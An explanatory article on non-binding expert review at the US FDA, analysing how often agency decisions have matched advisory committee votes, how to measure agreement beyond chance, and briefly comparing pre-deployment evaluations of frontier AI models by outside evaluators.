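# Non-binding expert review and how often decision-makers follow it, from FDA advisory committees to AI

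## What non-binding expert review is and how it works at the FDA

Non-binding review is expert assessment that a decision-maker is free to disregard, even if required to hear it before acting. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees that gave such advice to US federal bodies in fiscal year 2023. The best-measured case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. The FDA convenes advisory committees, panels of outside experts that discuss a medical product and usually vote on it. The law doesn't require the FDA to follow these votes, but its later actions have matched roughly 72% to 88% of them, depending on the years, the kinds of decision and the method of counting.

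Two other arrangements give the adviser more power. Under comply or explain, the decision-maker must either follow the advice or publish its reasons for not doing so. Under a binding veto, the decision-maker cannot go ahead without the reviewer's consent. The FDA has a veto over drug companies, which cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it, but an advisory committee's advice does not bind the FDA. FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* (2025) reproduces the regulation that leaves the FDA's Commissioner "sole discretion" over any matter a committee has considered.

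### One application, step by step

In 2025 the drug makers Otsuka and Lundbeck were seeking permission to sell Rexulti, an antipsychotic already on the market, for post-traumatic stress disorder too. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026) recounts what happened at the advisory committee ("adcomm" in industry shorthand), and the case shows how a review ordinarily proceeds.

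The FDA's own staff review an application first, with physicians, statisticians and other specialists each examining the evidence in their discipline. For every drug the FDA approves, the U.S. Code requires a summary review that records each discipline's conclusions, any disagreement within the team and how the team settled it. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. An advisory committee's advice supplements this work.

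The director of the review division usually decides whether to refer a particular case to a committee for advice, according to the FDA's own account of its committees. Draft guidance from the FDA (2008) gives three grounds for a referral: strong public interest, controversy, or a need for special expertise. One ground should generally be enough. If none applies, staff should generally not refer the matter, because meetings take a lot of time and money. The guidance's examples of matters to refer include the first product of its kind, a product whose risks and benefits look about equal, and a serious scientific disagreement among the FDA's own staff. Hard cases are therefore more likely than easy ones to reach a committee.

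If the FDA has never approved a drug's active ingredient before, the Code also requires the agency to refer the drug to a committee before approving it, or to summarise its reasons for not doing so in the letter that announces its action. This works like a comply-or-explain rule, as the FDA can skip the committee if it gives reasons. The duty did not apply to Rexulti, which was already on sale. The agency can go without advice for long stretches. BioSpace reported that after the Rexulti meeting in July 2025, no committee met on a drug application until 30 April 2026.

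The FDA must announce the date and topics of a meeting at least 15 days ahead. The members receive two briefing documents, one from the FDA's reviewers and one from the company, and the two sides often interpret the same trials differently. The FDA generally makes the meeting materials public. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff both present their case. The chair has to keep the presentations balanced, protect time for the committee's deliberation, and run the open public hearing, where patients, doctors and other members of the public can speak.

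The FDA then puts its question to the committee. Daval and colleagues reviewed the minutes of 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the wording varied substantially even when the underlying issue, approval, was the same. The FDA asked some committees whether the evidence supported approval, or whether the drug had a favourable balance of benefit and risk. It asked others to vote on safety and efficacy separately. It asked a few whether approval should wait for the results of a trial, so a "yes" counted against immediate approval. The researchers did not measure how much the wording affected the votes, but identified this as a subject for later work.

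All members answer the same question, which helps the FDA gauge the committee's collective view. They answer at the same time, a change the agency proposed in 2007 to keep members from influencing one another's votes, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007). A vote is positive if the majority favors approval and negative if the majority opposes it. On Rexulti, the members voted 10–1 that the companies had not done enough to show that the drug works in post-traumatic stress disorder.

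The FDA takes advice from the committee's discussion, including suggestions from individual members, as well as from its votes, and some meetings end without any vote. In Daval and colleagues' sample, 82 of the 409 meetings involved no vote on a regulatory action. Members at those meetings discussed matters such as how to design trials for a class of drugs.

In the last step, the FDA sends the applicant either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which means the agency will not approve the application in its present form. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the eCFR, the online text of the regulations, sets a standard period of 180 days for this step, with exceptions. The FDA rejected the Rexulti application in September 2025, two months after the vote.

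A company may reapply after a rejection. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*, reported on a drug that had been rejected twice before it won a positive vote in July 2026, when FDA scientists still had concerns about it. The committee and the agency's own reviewers can disagree, and FDA leaders then have to choose between them.

The FDA can also grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease before trials have shown that patients live longer or feel better. The drug must improve a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* recounts that the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm received accelerated approval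 after ten of eleven committee members had found the evidence of efficacy inadequate.

The FDA's practice falls somewhat short of "comply or explain". Under the U.S. Code, the responsible official must notify the affected parties of the final decision within 90 days of a committee's recommendation, or give the reasons why there is none yet. The official must also document the rationale for the decision. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must post its review documents online within 30 days. This duty does not cover refusals, so a refusal after a positive vote can leave a less complete public record. Neither the notification rule nor the posting rule requires the FDA to publish a reply to the committee.

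Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a consumer newsletter, argues that a formal committee vote makes the FDA more likely to state publicly why it decided against a committee's advice. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 survey of more than 400 committee members by the firm 3D Communications, in which 94% agreed that the FDA should develop a process for communicating its reasons when it goes against a committee.

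### The members and the 1972 law

The Secretary of Health and Human Services formally appoints the members of drug committees but may delegate that power to the head of one of the FDA's centres. A committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair, and each serves for one to four years. The FDA adds temporary members when reviewing a product requires knowledge that the standing members lack. Anyone may nominate themselves or someone else.

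Most members are scientists and physicians, but the U.S. Code also provides for a representative of consumers and a representative of drug manufacturers with no direct stake in the matter. At least two members must be specialists in the disease the drug would treat. Full-time federal employees who work on administering the drug law may not vote. In April 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's Commissioner, moved to limit the role of company employees. BioSpace reported that industry representatives could still attend meetings but would lose their place on the committee.

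The FDA screens members for conflicts of interest. Its *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2024) distinguishes between financial interests that may legally require a member to step aside and other ties that would only look bad. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that federal agencies require financial disclosures from members who serve for their own judgement, but do not check for conflicts among members who speak for a group, since a representative is expected to be partial.

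These arrangements rest on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed it out of concern that advisory committees had multiplied and were operating inconsistently and out of public view. The Senate committee that reported on the bill saw a risk that private interests could use unmonitored committees to influence officials. The current text, the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), makes committees solely advisory unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. Congress could therefore give a committee binding power, but would have to do so expressly.

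Most of the Act concerns procedure. Each committee needs a charter setting out its purpose and duties, and generally lapses after two years unless the government renews it. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. Meetings are open to the public, but officials may close all or part of one, for example to protect trade secrets. They did so at only two of the 409 meetings Daval and colleagues examined. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and the public can inspect its papers unless freedom-of-information law exempts them.

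The Act contains much less about what happens to the advice afterwards. When a committee that advises the President issues a public report, the President must tell Congress within a year what the government will do about it, or why it will do nothing. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that the Act creates no similar duty to respond to other committees, and the FDA's are among these.

Under the Act, a federal officer must also call or approve each meeting, approve its agenda and attend it, and may adjourn it in the public interest. Together with the rules on referral and appointment, these powers let the FDA largely decide when to seek advice, from whom and on what question. The Act requires safeguards against undue influence by the appointing authority, but a committee cannot take up a drug on its own initiative.

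### Agreement, departure and override

Researchers compare committee votes with the FDA's later decisions to learn how much weight the votes carry. This table uses invented numbers for 100 applications on which a committee voted.

| | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive vote | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Negative vote | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of recommendations that match the decision-maker's later action. Here the FDA approved 65 drugs after a positive vote and withheld approval from 20 after a negative one, so the rate for all 100 votes is 85%. The FDA followed 93% of the positive votes (65 of 70) but only 67% of the negative votes (20 of 30).

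The other 15 cases are departures, in which the final action differed from the recommendation for any reason. An override is a departure made on essentially the same evidence that the advisers saw. Suppose that six of the ten drugs approved after a negative vote had succeeded in a new trial between the vote and the approval, and that the FDA turned down two of the five drugs with a positive vote because inspectors later found faults at the factory. The remaining four approvals and three rejections would be overrides, so the FDA would have departed from the advice in 15% of cases and overridden it in 7%.

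Daval and colleagues describe three real cases that divide in the same way. In each, the committee wanted the FDA to delay its decision until a trial had reported. For pembrolizumab, a cancer drug whose maker was seeking approval for an additional use in breast cancer, the FDA waited for the results and then approved the new use without reconvening the committee to look at the new data. It approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the results were in. A tally of votes and eventual approvals would put all three in the same cell of the table, but the FDA overrode its advisers only on selinexor and olaparib.

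Filling in the table also takes some judgement. Daval and colleagues treated the majority vote as the committee's recommendation and left out ties. If a committee voted on several uses of a drug and favoured just one, they recorded a positive vote. They also had to choose when to check the outcome, because a drug the FDA has not approved one year after the meeting may be approved in the fourth year, which would move the case from one column to the other.

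### The AI counterpart

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, also receive advice that they may ignore. In a pre-deployment assessment, an outside evaluator, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI), tests a model before its release and reports its findings to the developer. The developer then decides whether to release the model. Unlike the FDA, which judges other companies' products, the developer is judging its own. When the FDA accepted the vote against Rexulti, Otsuka and Lundbeck lost the prospective sales. A developer that holds back a model because of an evaluator's warning gives up its own revenue, and perhaps its lead over competitors.

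## How often FDA decisions have matched committee votes

Since 2006, researchers, consultants and analysts have published at least eight counts of how often the FDA acted as its committees had recommended. Seven of them cover several years each and range from 72% to 88%. The eighth covers only 2025 and gives 57%. Their authors waited different lengths of time before checking what the FDA had done. The waiting time hardly changes the overall rate, but it can reverse the finding on whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

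### Two small counts from 2001 to 2010

The lowest multi-year rate of agreement comes from Public Citizen's *Suboptimum Use of FDA Drug Advisory Committees* (2006), a letter in *The Lancet* by Asa Tapley, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group's research arm. They recorded whether each vote favoured the drug, then used an online catalogue of approved products to check what the FDA decided in the following 12 months. The decision did not match the vote in 20 of 71 cases, or 28%. The 71 votes come from 2001 to 2004. Daval and colleagues cite the figure as covering 1997 to 2006, which is the period of a wider database of meetings that the letter also used.

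Tapley, Lurie and Wolfe thought 28% was high, especially because a company can produce little new data within a year. If the evidence hardly changed between vote and decision, most of the 20 departures were overrides. But the letter gives no reasons for the individual decisions, and some may have depended on matters the committee never discussed. The FDA was no more likely to go against a favourable vote than an unfavourable one.

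*FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes* (Ma, Singh and colleagues, 2013), written for the consultancy McKinsey, found a much higher rate for a period that includes the same four years. It started with 543 drug meetings held from 2001 to 2010, of which 190 concerned an original application for a new drug or biologic (a medicine derived from living material). It then counted only the 63 of these at which members voted directly on approval. The FDA approved 43 of the 49 products that won a majority and did not approve 12 of the 14 that lost, so its decisions matched the votes in 55 of 63 cases, or 87%. The paper gives no cut-off date for the FDA's decision.

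Chance could produce much of the gap between the two counts because the samples are so small. Public Citizen's 71 votes are consistent with an underlying departure rate of about 19% to 40%, and the 63 votes in the McKinsey sample are consistent with a rate of about 7% to 23%.

Ma and colleagues also measured how long approval took. The median was 140 days when at least two-thirds of the members had voted for the product, 191 days when between one-third and two-thirds had, and 699 days when fewer than one-third had. Only two products in the sample won approval after a negative vote, so the 699-day median is based on at most two cases. Daval and colleagues later found almost the same number in a much larger sample.

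### The 376 votes of 2008 to 2015

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered medical devices as well as drugs. According to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), the FDA held 759 committee meetings in the eight years studied, 404 of them with voting questions, and the researchers analysed 376. They reduced each meeting to a single yes-or-no question and checked whether the FDA took the corresponding action within a year. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that this loses some of the discussion, because a member who votes yes with serious doubts counts the same as one who has none.

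By this rule, the FDA departed from the committee's advice 83 times, or in 22% of cases. It was stricter than the committee in 62 of those cases and more lenient in 21. The breakdown below uses the figures Brennan reported, except for the number of stricter decisions on new uses, which was calculated from them by subtraction.

| Question before the committee | Votes | FDA stricter | FDA laxer | All departures |
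|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve a new product | 271 | 48 | 8 | 56 (21%) |
| Approve a new use of an existing product | 78 | 13 | 1 | 14 (18%) |
| Take a safety action | 27 | 1 | 12 | 13 (48%) |
| Total | 376 | 62 | 21 | 83 (22%) |

The committees voted for products much more often than against them, so the FDA had many more chances to be stricter than to be laxer. Zhang and colleagues took the three-to-one split as a sign that the FDA is more conservative than its committees, but the difference is slight when measured as a share of each kind of recommendation. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable recommendations and laxer after 19% of unfavourable ones.

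The safety questions asked whether the FDA should add a warning to a product's label, impose special controls on its use or withdraw it from sale. Almost half of these votes ended in a departure, and in 12 of the 13 departures the FDA had not taken the recommended step within a year. When the FDA departed from its advisers, it was usually stricter than they were about approvals and laxer about safety, but in both situations it usually departed by not acting. Of the 83 departures, 61 were approvals that the committee supported and the FDA withheld, and 12 were safety actions that the FDA did not take.

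BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* (2019) reports the paper's explanation that the FDA can postpone its decision and ask a company for more information or another trial, while a committee has to vote on the evidence it has that day. Of the 48 new products that the FDA held back after a positive vote, 29 were later approved. Zhang hypothesized that the FDA may be reluctant to act on safety because it wants to preserve its credibility.

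### Divided committees

The FDA was more likely to follow a committee whose members largely agreed. According to BioWorld, an association this strong would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times if the size of the majority made no difference. Joseph Ross, the study's senior author, told MedCity News that lack of consensus was the only variable that predicted when the FDA would depart from a committee's vote, though the paper's abstract also lists safety questions. Media coverage, statements by public speakers and members' conflicts of interest had no detectable association with departures, which Ross found surprising given earlier research.

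Tapley, Lurie and Wolfe had looked for an effect of close votes and found none, but they had only 20 departures to examine and could easily have missed an effect. The larger study therefore deserves more weight on this question.

Part of the association follows from how researchers code votes. Votes of 7–6 and 13–0 each count as a single recommendation, even though one member switching sides would have reversed the 7–6 result. An FDA official who goes against the 7–6 vote still agrees with six of the thirteen experts. Lopsided votes were more common, at least in the McKinsey sample, where about two-thirds or more of the members took the same side in 87% of the meetings.

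Tied votes have no majority, and researchers count them differently. Daval and colleagues left out five ties, four of which ended in approval. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted three ties as mismatches and found that 75 of 88 votes (85%) matched the FDA's action within 12 months. Leaving out the ties would have raised the rate to 88%.

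### Later counts, and whether agreement has risen

*Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* (Gingery, 2023) reports a count by 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for committee meetings, covering votes on drugs, biologics and devices from 2017 to 2022. The FDA's decision matched the committee's vote after 86% of the 133 meetings. The agency rejected the product after a positive vote in 12 cases and approved it after a negative vote in six. The firm looked only at the FDA's first action after the meeting, so a product that received a complete response letter counted as not approved even if the company reapplied and succeeded. The count left out applications still awaiting a decision and emergency authorisations for COVID-19 products.

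The agreement rate varied little between types of application. It was 88% for products on the FDA's faster priority track and 85% for the rest, and nearly identical for rare-disease drugs and other products. It was somewhat higher for supplements to existing approvals (93%) than for original applications (84%).

Daval and colleagues considered only drugs, but over a longer period. At 314 of the 409 meetings they studied, members voted on a new drug, a new use, a safety action or the withdrawal of an accelerated approval. The researchers excluded five ties, three cases they could not classify and eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced. Of the remaining 298 votes, 262 (88%) matched the FDA's position as of 30 November 2022. The rates were similar for new drugs (182 of 207), new uses (51 of 57) and safety actions (23 of 26). On withdrawals of accelerated approval, the FDA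 matched six of eight votes. In the other two cases, it sought a withdrawal that the committee had opposed.

| Count | Period of votes | Products | When the authors checked | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Public Citizen | 2001–2004 | Drugs | Within 12 months | 51 of 71 (72%) |
| Ma and colleagues | 2001–2010 | New drugs and biologics | No stated limit | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | Drugs and devices | Within 12 months | 293 of 376 (78%) |
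| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | Drugs | 30 November 2022 | 262 of 298 (88%) |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | Drugs | Within 12 months | 75 of 88 (85%) |
| 3D Communications, in Gingery | 2017–2022 | Drugs, biologics and devices | First FDA action | 115 of 133 (86%) |

Gingery's article describes disagreement as "an increasingly rare event" because 3D Communications found an agreement rate of 86%, compared with the 78% that Zhang and colleagues found for 2008 to 2015. In 2022, the last year 3D Communications counted, the FDA agreed with every recommendation. But Zhang and colleagues included 27 safety questions, while 3D Communications counted decisions on applications. Without the safety questions, the rate for 2008 to 2015 would have been 80%, so including them explains about two points of the eight-point difference.

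Other evidence also makes a general rise doubtful. In a master's thesis, *An Analysis of Differential Acceptance Rates of Advisory Committee Recommendations*, Neeraj (2019) found that the FDA accepted 86% of its drug committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2017. Zhang and colleagues found 78% for a period that includes most of those years. The thesis left out devices, which may account for some of the difference. Daval and colleagues applied the same rules to twelve years of votes and found no trend. Agreement was lowest in 2014, when the FDA matched 19 of 26 votes.

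Acceptance rates differ more between committees than between periods, but the differences between committees are often based on few cases. In Neeraj's count, the rate ranged from 67% for the committee on bone, reproductive and urologic drugs to 100% for the one on arthritis drugs. Neeraj attributes departures partly to close votes, the novelty of the drug and problems with manufacturing sites. In Daval and colleagues' sample, the FDA matched only three of seven votes by the committee on nonprescription drugs, but at least 78% of the votes by each of the ten committees that met most often.

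### Stricter or more lenient than the advisers?

Zhang and colleagues found that when the FDA departed from a committee's recommendation, it was usually stricter. But Daval and colleagues concluded that when the two differed, the FDA was more likely to favour approval. Both studies cover 2010 to 2015, so a change of attitude at the agency is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

Accounting for the waiting time resolves most of the conflict. Daval and colleagues checked the votes on new drugs one year after each meeting and again on 30 November 2022.

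| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | After one year | By November 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive vote, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Negative vote, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All matches | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Departures with the FDA stricter | 22 | 5 |
| Departures with the FDA more lenient | 8 | 20 |

After one year, the FDA had departed from the committee's vote in 30 cases, and it was stricter than the committee in 22 of them (73%). Zhang and colleagues found almost the same share, 75%, with the same waiting time. By November 2022 there were 25 departures, and the FDA was more lenient than the committee in 20 of them.

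The totals shrink slightly between the two checks because eight drugs went before a committee twice, and the later check counts only the second vote. Even allowing for this, the FDA approved at least 15 drugs with positive votes after the first year, which changed them from departures to matches. It also approved at least 12 drugs with negative votes after the first year, which changed them from matches to departures. The overall rate barely changes because these shifts nearly cancel, though both make the FDA look more lenient.

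Any regulator that lets companies reapply will tend to show this drift, because a product it refuses may be approved later. The 67% figure for negative votes therefore reflects only decisions made by the check in November 2022. A drug that a committee voted down in 2010 had more than twelve years to win approval before that check, while one voted down in late 2021 had about a year. The figure could well be lower today.

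The FDA's decisions on new uses of existing drugs did not shift in the same way. They matched 18 of 21 negative votes both after one year and in November 2022, while matches with the 36 positive votes rose only from 31 to 33.

#### How many departures were overrides

The time between vote and approval gives some idea of how often the FDA overrode its committees. Among the new drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A quarter of the approvals after a negative vote took more than 1,567 days (over four years), which is long enough for a company to finish another trial and submit the results. Many of the 20 lenient departures therefore probably followed new evidence and were not overrides. Daval and colleagues also suggest that new evidence "may have emerged", but they do not report what had changed for each drug.

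The eight approvals that came within a year of a negative vote are the most likely to have been overrides. They followed 12% of the 66 negative votes, compared with the 33% that count as departures in the later check. Even a quick approval can rest on data the committee did not see. MedCity News reported that the FDA based its approval of selinexor partly on confidential early data from the trial that the committee had wanted to see finished, so that approval was less clearly an override than its timing suggests.

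The FDA seldom asks its advisers whether new evidence has changed their minds. Of the 26 drugs it eventually approved after a negative vote, only six went back to a committee first. All six then got a positive vote. This suggests that better evidence can persuade a committee, but the FDA may have sent back the drugs with the most convincing new data, so the other 20 might not have won a positive vote.

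Checking outcomes long after a vote also hides some departures. If the FDA refuses a drug that a committee supported and approves it years later, the case counts as a match, although the FDA did not initially follow the advice. The first-action rule that 3D Communications used avoids this problem and comes closest to measuring how the FDA responds to a vote. By that rule, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 12 cases and more lenient in six. Some of the 12 rejections may have had causes that the committee never considered.

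Daval and colleagues also used survival analysis, which compares waiting times even when some of the waits have not ended, and so avoids the choice of a cut-off date. Their hazard ratio was 9.4 (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 14.8), meaning that among drugs still awaiting approval at any given time, those with a positive vote were approved at about nine times the rate of those with a negative vote. A positive vote is thus a strong sign that the FDA will approve a drug, and soon, whether or not the vote itself influences the decision.

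#### What waiting time leaves unexplained

Even after one year, Daval and colleagues' agreement rate for new drugs was 86%, well above the 79% for new products in the 2008 to 2015 study. Devices and the rules for turning a meeting into a single vote may both help explain the difference. Daval and colleagues counted support for any one use as a positive vote, and approval for any use then counted as a match. They acknowledge that they could not systematically compare the uses the FDA approved with those the committee had supported, because the voting questions often did not specify a use. In some of their matches, the FDA may therefore have granted a broader or narrower approval than the committee had in mind.

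The two studies differ even more on safety votes. Daval and colleagues found 23 matches in 26 votes, while Zhang and colleagues found 14 in 27. Timing could again explain some of the gap. If the FDA took two years to add a warning, the vote would count as a departure under the one-year rule but as a match under the longer one. The departures went in the same direction in both studies, though. In all three that Daval and colleagues found, the FDA declined to take a step that the committee had recommended.

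### The 2025 count

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against its committees on three of seven occasions (43%) in 2025, compared with 16% for 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved two drugs after negative votes, UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep, and rejected one, Seikagaku's SI-6603, after a positive vote.

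Seven cases are too few to establish that the FDA has changed its behaviour. If it still had a 16% chance of departing from each recommendation, it would depart from three or more in seven about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 10% to 82%, which includes every multi-year rate in the earlier counts. If the FDA had followed one more recommendation, the departure rate would have been 29%, about what Public Citizen found for 2001 to 2004.

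The sample is also narrow. Worst Pills, Best Pills News counted 11 FDA committee meetings of all kinds between January and 6 November 2025, compared with 38 in 2024. When the FDA asks for advice so rarely, the cases it refers may differ from those of earlier years, which makes comparison with the 16% even harder.

The three departures are more unusual for their direction than their number. Two were approvals after a negative vote, and both came within a year of the meeting, so a long wait for new evidence cannot explain them. 3D Communications had found only six such approvals among 133 meetings in the six years to 2022. Two more in a single year might mark the start of a more lenient policy, or they might equally reflect the merits of the two drugs.

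No comparable tally is available for 2026. The year's votes include unanimous support for a Moderna flu vaccine in June (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, another committee voted 9–3 that Capricor had not shown that its cell therapy works against heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had already refused the therapy in July 2025, and the company had come back with a new trial (FDA Law Blog, 2026, *The FDA AdComm Reboot*).

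## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

The FDA could match most of its committees' votes even if no vote ever changed a decision. The agency and its advisers both favour approval in most cases, they read the same trials, and the FDA chooses which drugs the advisers see. Any of these can raise the agreement rate.

### Agreement by chance

The 207 votes on new drugs that Daval and colleagues checked in November 2022 give an idea of how often advisory committees and the FDA could agree simply because both lean towards approval.

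| | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive vote | 142 | 5 | 147 |
| Negative vote | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 162 | 45 | 207 |

The FDA's actions matched 182 of the votes, or 88%. But 147 of the votes were positive, so the FDA would have matched 71% of all the votes if it had approved every drug without review.

A fairer benchmark is an agency that approves as often as the FDA did (162 times in 207, or 78%) but takes no notice of the votes. It would approve 78% of the drugs the committees favoured and 78% of those they opposed. Its expected agreement with the committees is the chance that vote and decision both favour approval, plus the chance that both go against it:

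expected agreement = (147/207 × 162/207) + (60/207 × 45/207) = 0.556 + 0.063 = 0.619

So about 62% of the votes would match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen devised for comparing two raters, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two sides covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.879 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619) = 0.68

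Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. With 207 votes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.80. Kappa and its interval can also be calculated for other counts that include all four cells of the table, such as the one by Ma and colleagues.

| Votes | Observed | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New drugs, 2010–2021, outcome in November 2022 | 88% | 62% | 0.68 |
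| New drugs, 2010–2021, outcome after one year | 86% | 55% | 0.69 |
| New uses, 2010–2021, outcome in November 2022 | 89% | 53% | 0.77 |
| New drugs and biologics, 2001–2010 (Ma and colleagues) | 87% | 62% | 0.67 |

Changing the waiting time reverses the answer on whether the FDA is stricter than its advisers, but it hardly affects kappa. The higher figure for new uses comes from only 57 votes, and its confidence interval easily includes the other three figures.

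Chance therefore explains much of the headline agreement rate, but not all of it. The FDA eventually approved 97% of the drugs with a positive vote and 33% of those with a negative one, whereas an agency that ignored the votes would have approved about 78% of each. Votes and decisions are clearly associated, but kappa doesn't measure whether the votes influenced the decisions. A weather forecaster who was always right would have a kappa of 1 without affecting the weather.

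### Whether the votes move the decisions

Daval and colleagues offer several explanations for the high agreement. The committee may convince the FDA, its members may correctly predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. The agreement rate cannot distinguish between these explanations because each would produce the same votes and outcomes.

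Committee members have a lot of information to help them predict the FDA's decision. The agency's briefing document gives them a detailed critique of the company's evidence weeks before the meeting, according to the National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. They therefore usually know the agency staff's concerns before they vote.

The July 2026 meeting on Capricor's therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an example. Capricor had changed its main measure of success and other parts of its statistical plan after the last patient's last visit. According to the FDA Law Blog, the FDA's staff analysed the trial using the version of the plan that predated most of the data collection, and found no statistically significant effect. They put this analysis in the briefing book and presented it at the meeting. The committee members were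 also troubled that the result seemed to depend on how the company had treated data from a few patients, and they voted 9–3 against. The staff may have persuaded them, or they may have spotted a real weakness that any competent statistician would have found. In either case, a refusal by the FDA after such a vote would count as agreement, but it would be hard to credit the committee with the refusal.

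The format of the briefing material may also matter. Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's head of cancer medicine, wanted the staff and the company to write a joint document for every meeting on a cancer drug. Caleb Alexander, a former member of the committee that reviewed the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, thought this was risky because of the experience with that drug (Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint* sets out both positions). A joint document could make it harder for committee members to see where the staff and the company disagree.

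#### The question and the panel

FDA staff write the voting questions, and some aren't about the decision the agency has to make. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reproduces several. On eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the FDA asked whether the company had provided substantial evidence that the drug produces a certain protein at a level reasonably likely to predict a benefit (5 yes, 8 no). It then asked whether the clinical results provided substantial evidence that the drug works (3 yes, 7 no, 3 abstentions). On Aduhelm, it asked whether one trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Researchers have to translate answers like these into a vote for or against approval before they can compare them with the FDA's decision.

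A question put to a committee can also leave out the grounds on which the FDA later acts. Some of the advisers who resigned over Aduhelm said the FDA had told them it would not treat a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, as a stand-in for clinical benefit. The FDA then gave amyloid reduction as its main reason for approving the drug, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory* (2022).

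Daval and Kesselheim recommend that every meeting on an approval include at least one "confirmable" question, worded so that the FDA's decision must either follow the answer or go against it. They suggest a standard form that asks whether there is substantial evidence to approve the drug for a named use, then asks members to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, which would separate a confident yes from a reluctant one.

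Many drugs eventually win approval after a negative vote. This leads Genevieve Kanter, a public policy professor at the University of Southern California, to suspect that the FDA's real question to its committees is "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?", according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). If she is right, a negative vote gives the company a list of things to fix, and a later approval need not go against the advice.

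Choosing the members is another possible way to steer a committee. This would be easiest with temporary members, who filled half the voting seats in the 88 meetings that Chaudhry and colleagues studied. The temporary members' recommendation matched the FDA's action at 77 meetings (87.5%) and the permanent members' at 71 (80.7%). Steering would produce a gap in this direction, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.22). The comparison is also not a strong test of steering. Temporary members may agree with the FDA more often because they know the disease better, and the government appoints the permanent members too.

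In a more troubling case, the FDA sought advice in the summer of 2026 on easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel included experts who promote these products (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). Before the meeting, FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). On 23 July the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, although there was little substantive evidence that they are safe or beneficial (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). If the FDA eases the restrictions, a count of votes and decisions will show only that it followed its advisers.

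### What would isolate influence

To measure the influence of a vote, researchers would need to know what the FDA would have done without it. The agency's reviewers could record a provisional decision before each meeting. Suppose they leaned towards approving 40 drugs, and the committees then supported 30 and opposed 10. If the FDA then approved 29 of the 30 but only four of the 10, the votes or the arguments behind them probably changed some decisions, because the reviewers had leaned towards approving all 40. If it approved 29 of the 30 and nine of the 10, the votes made little difference. The reviewers should also record how confident they are, since the 10 drugs the committees opposed may have been the ones they already doubted.

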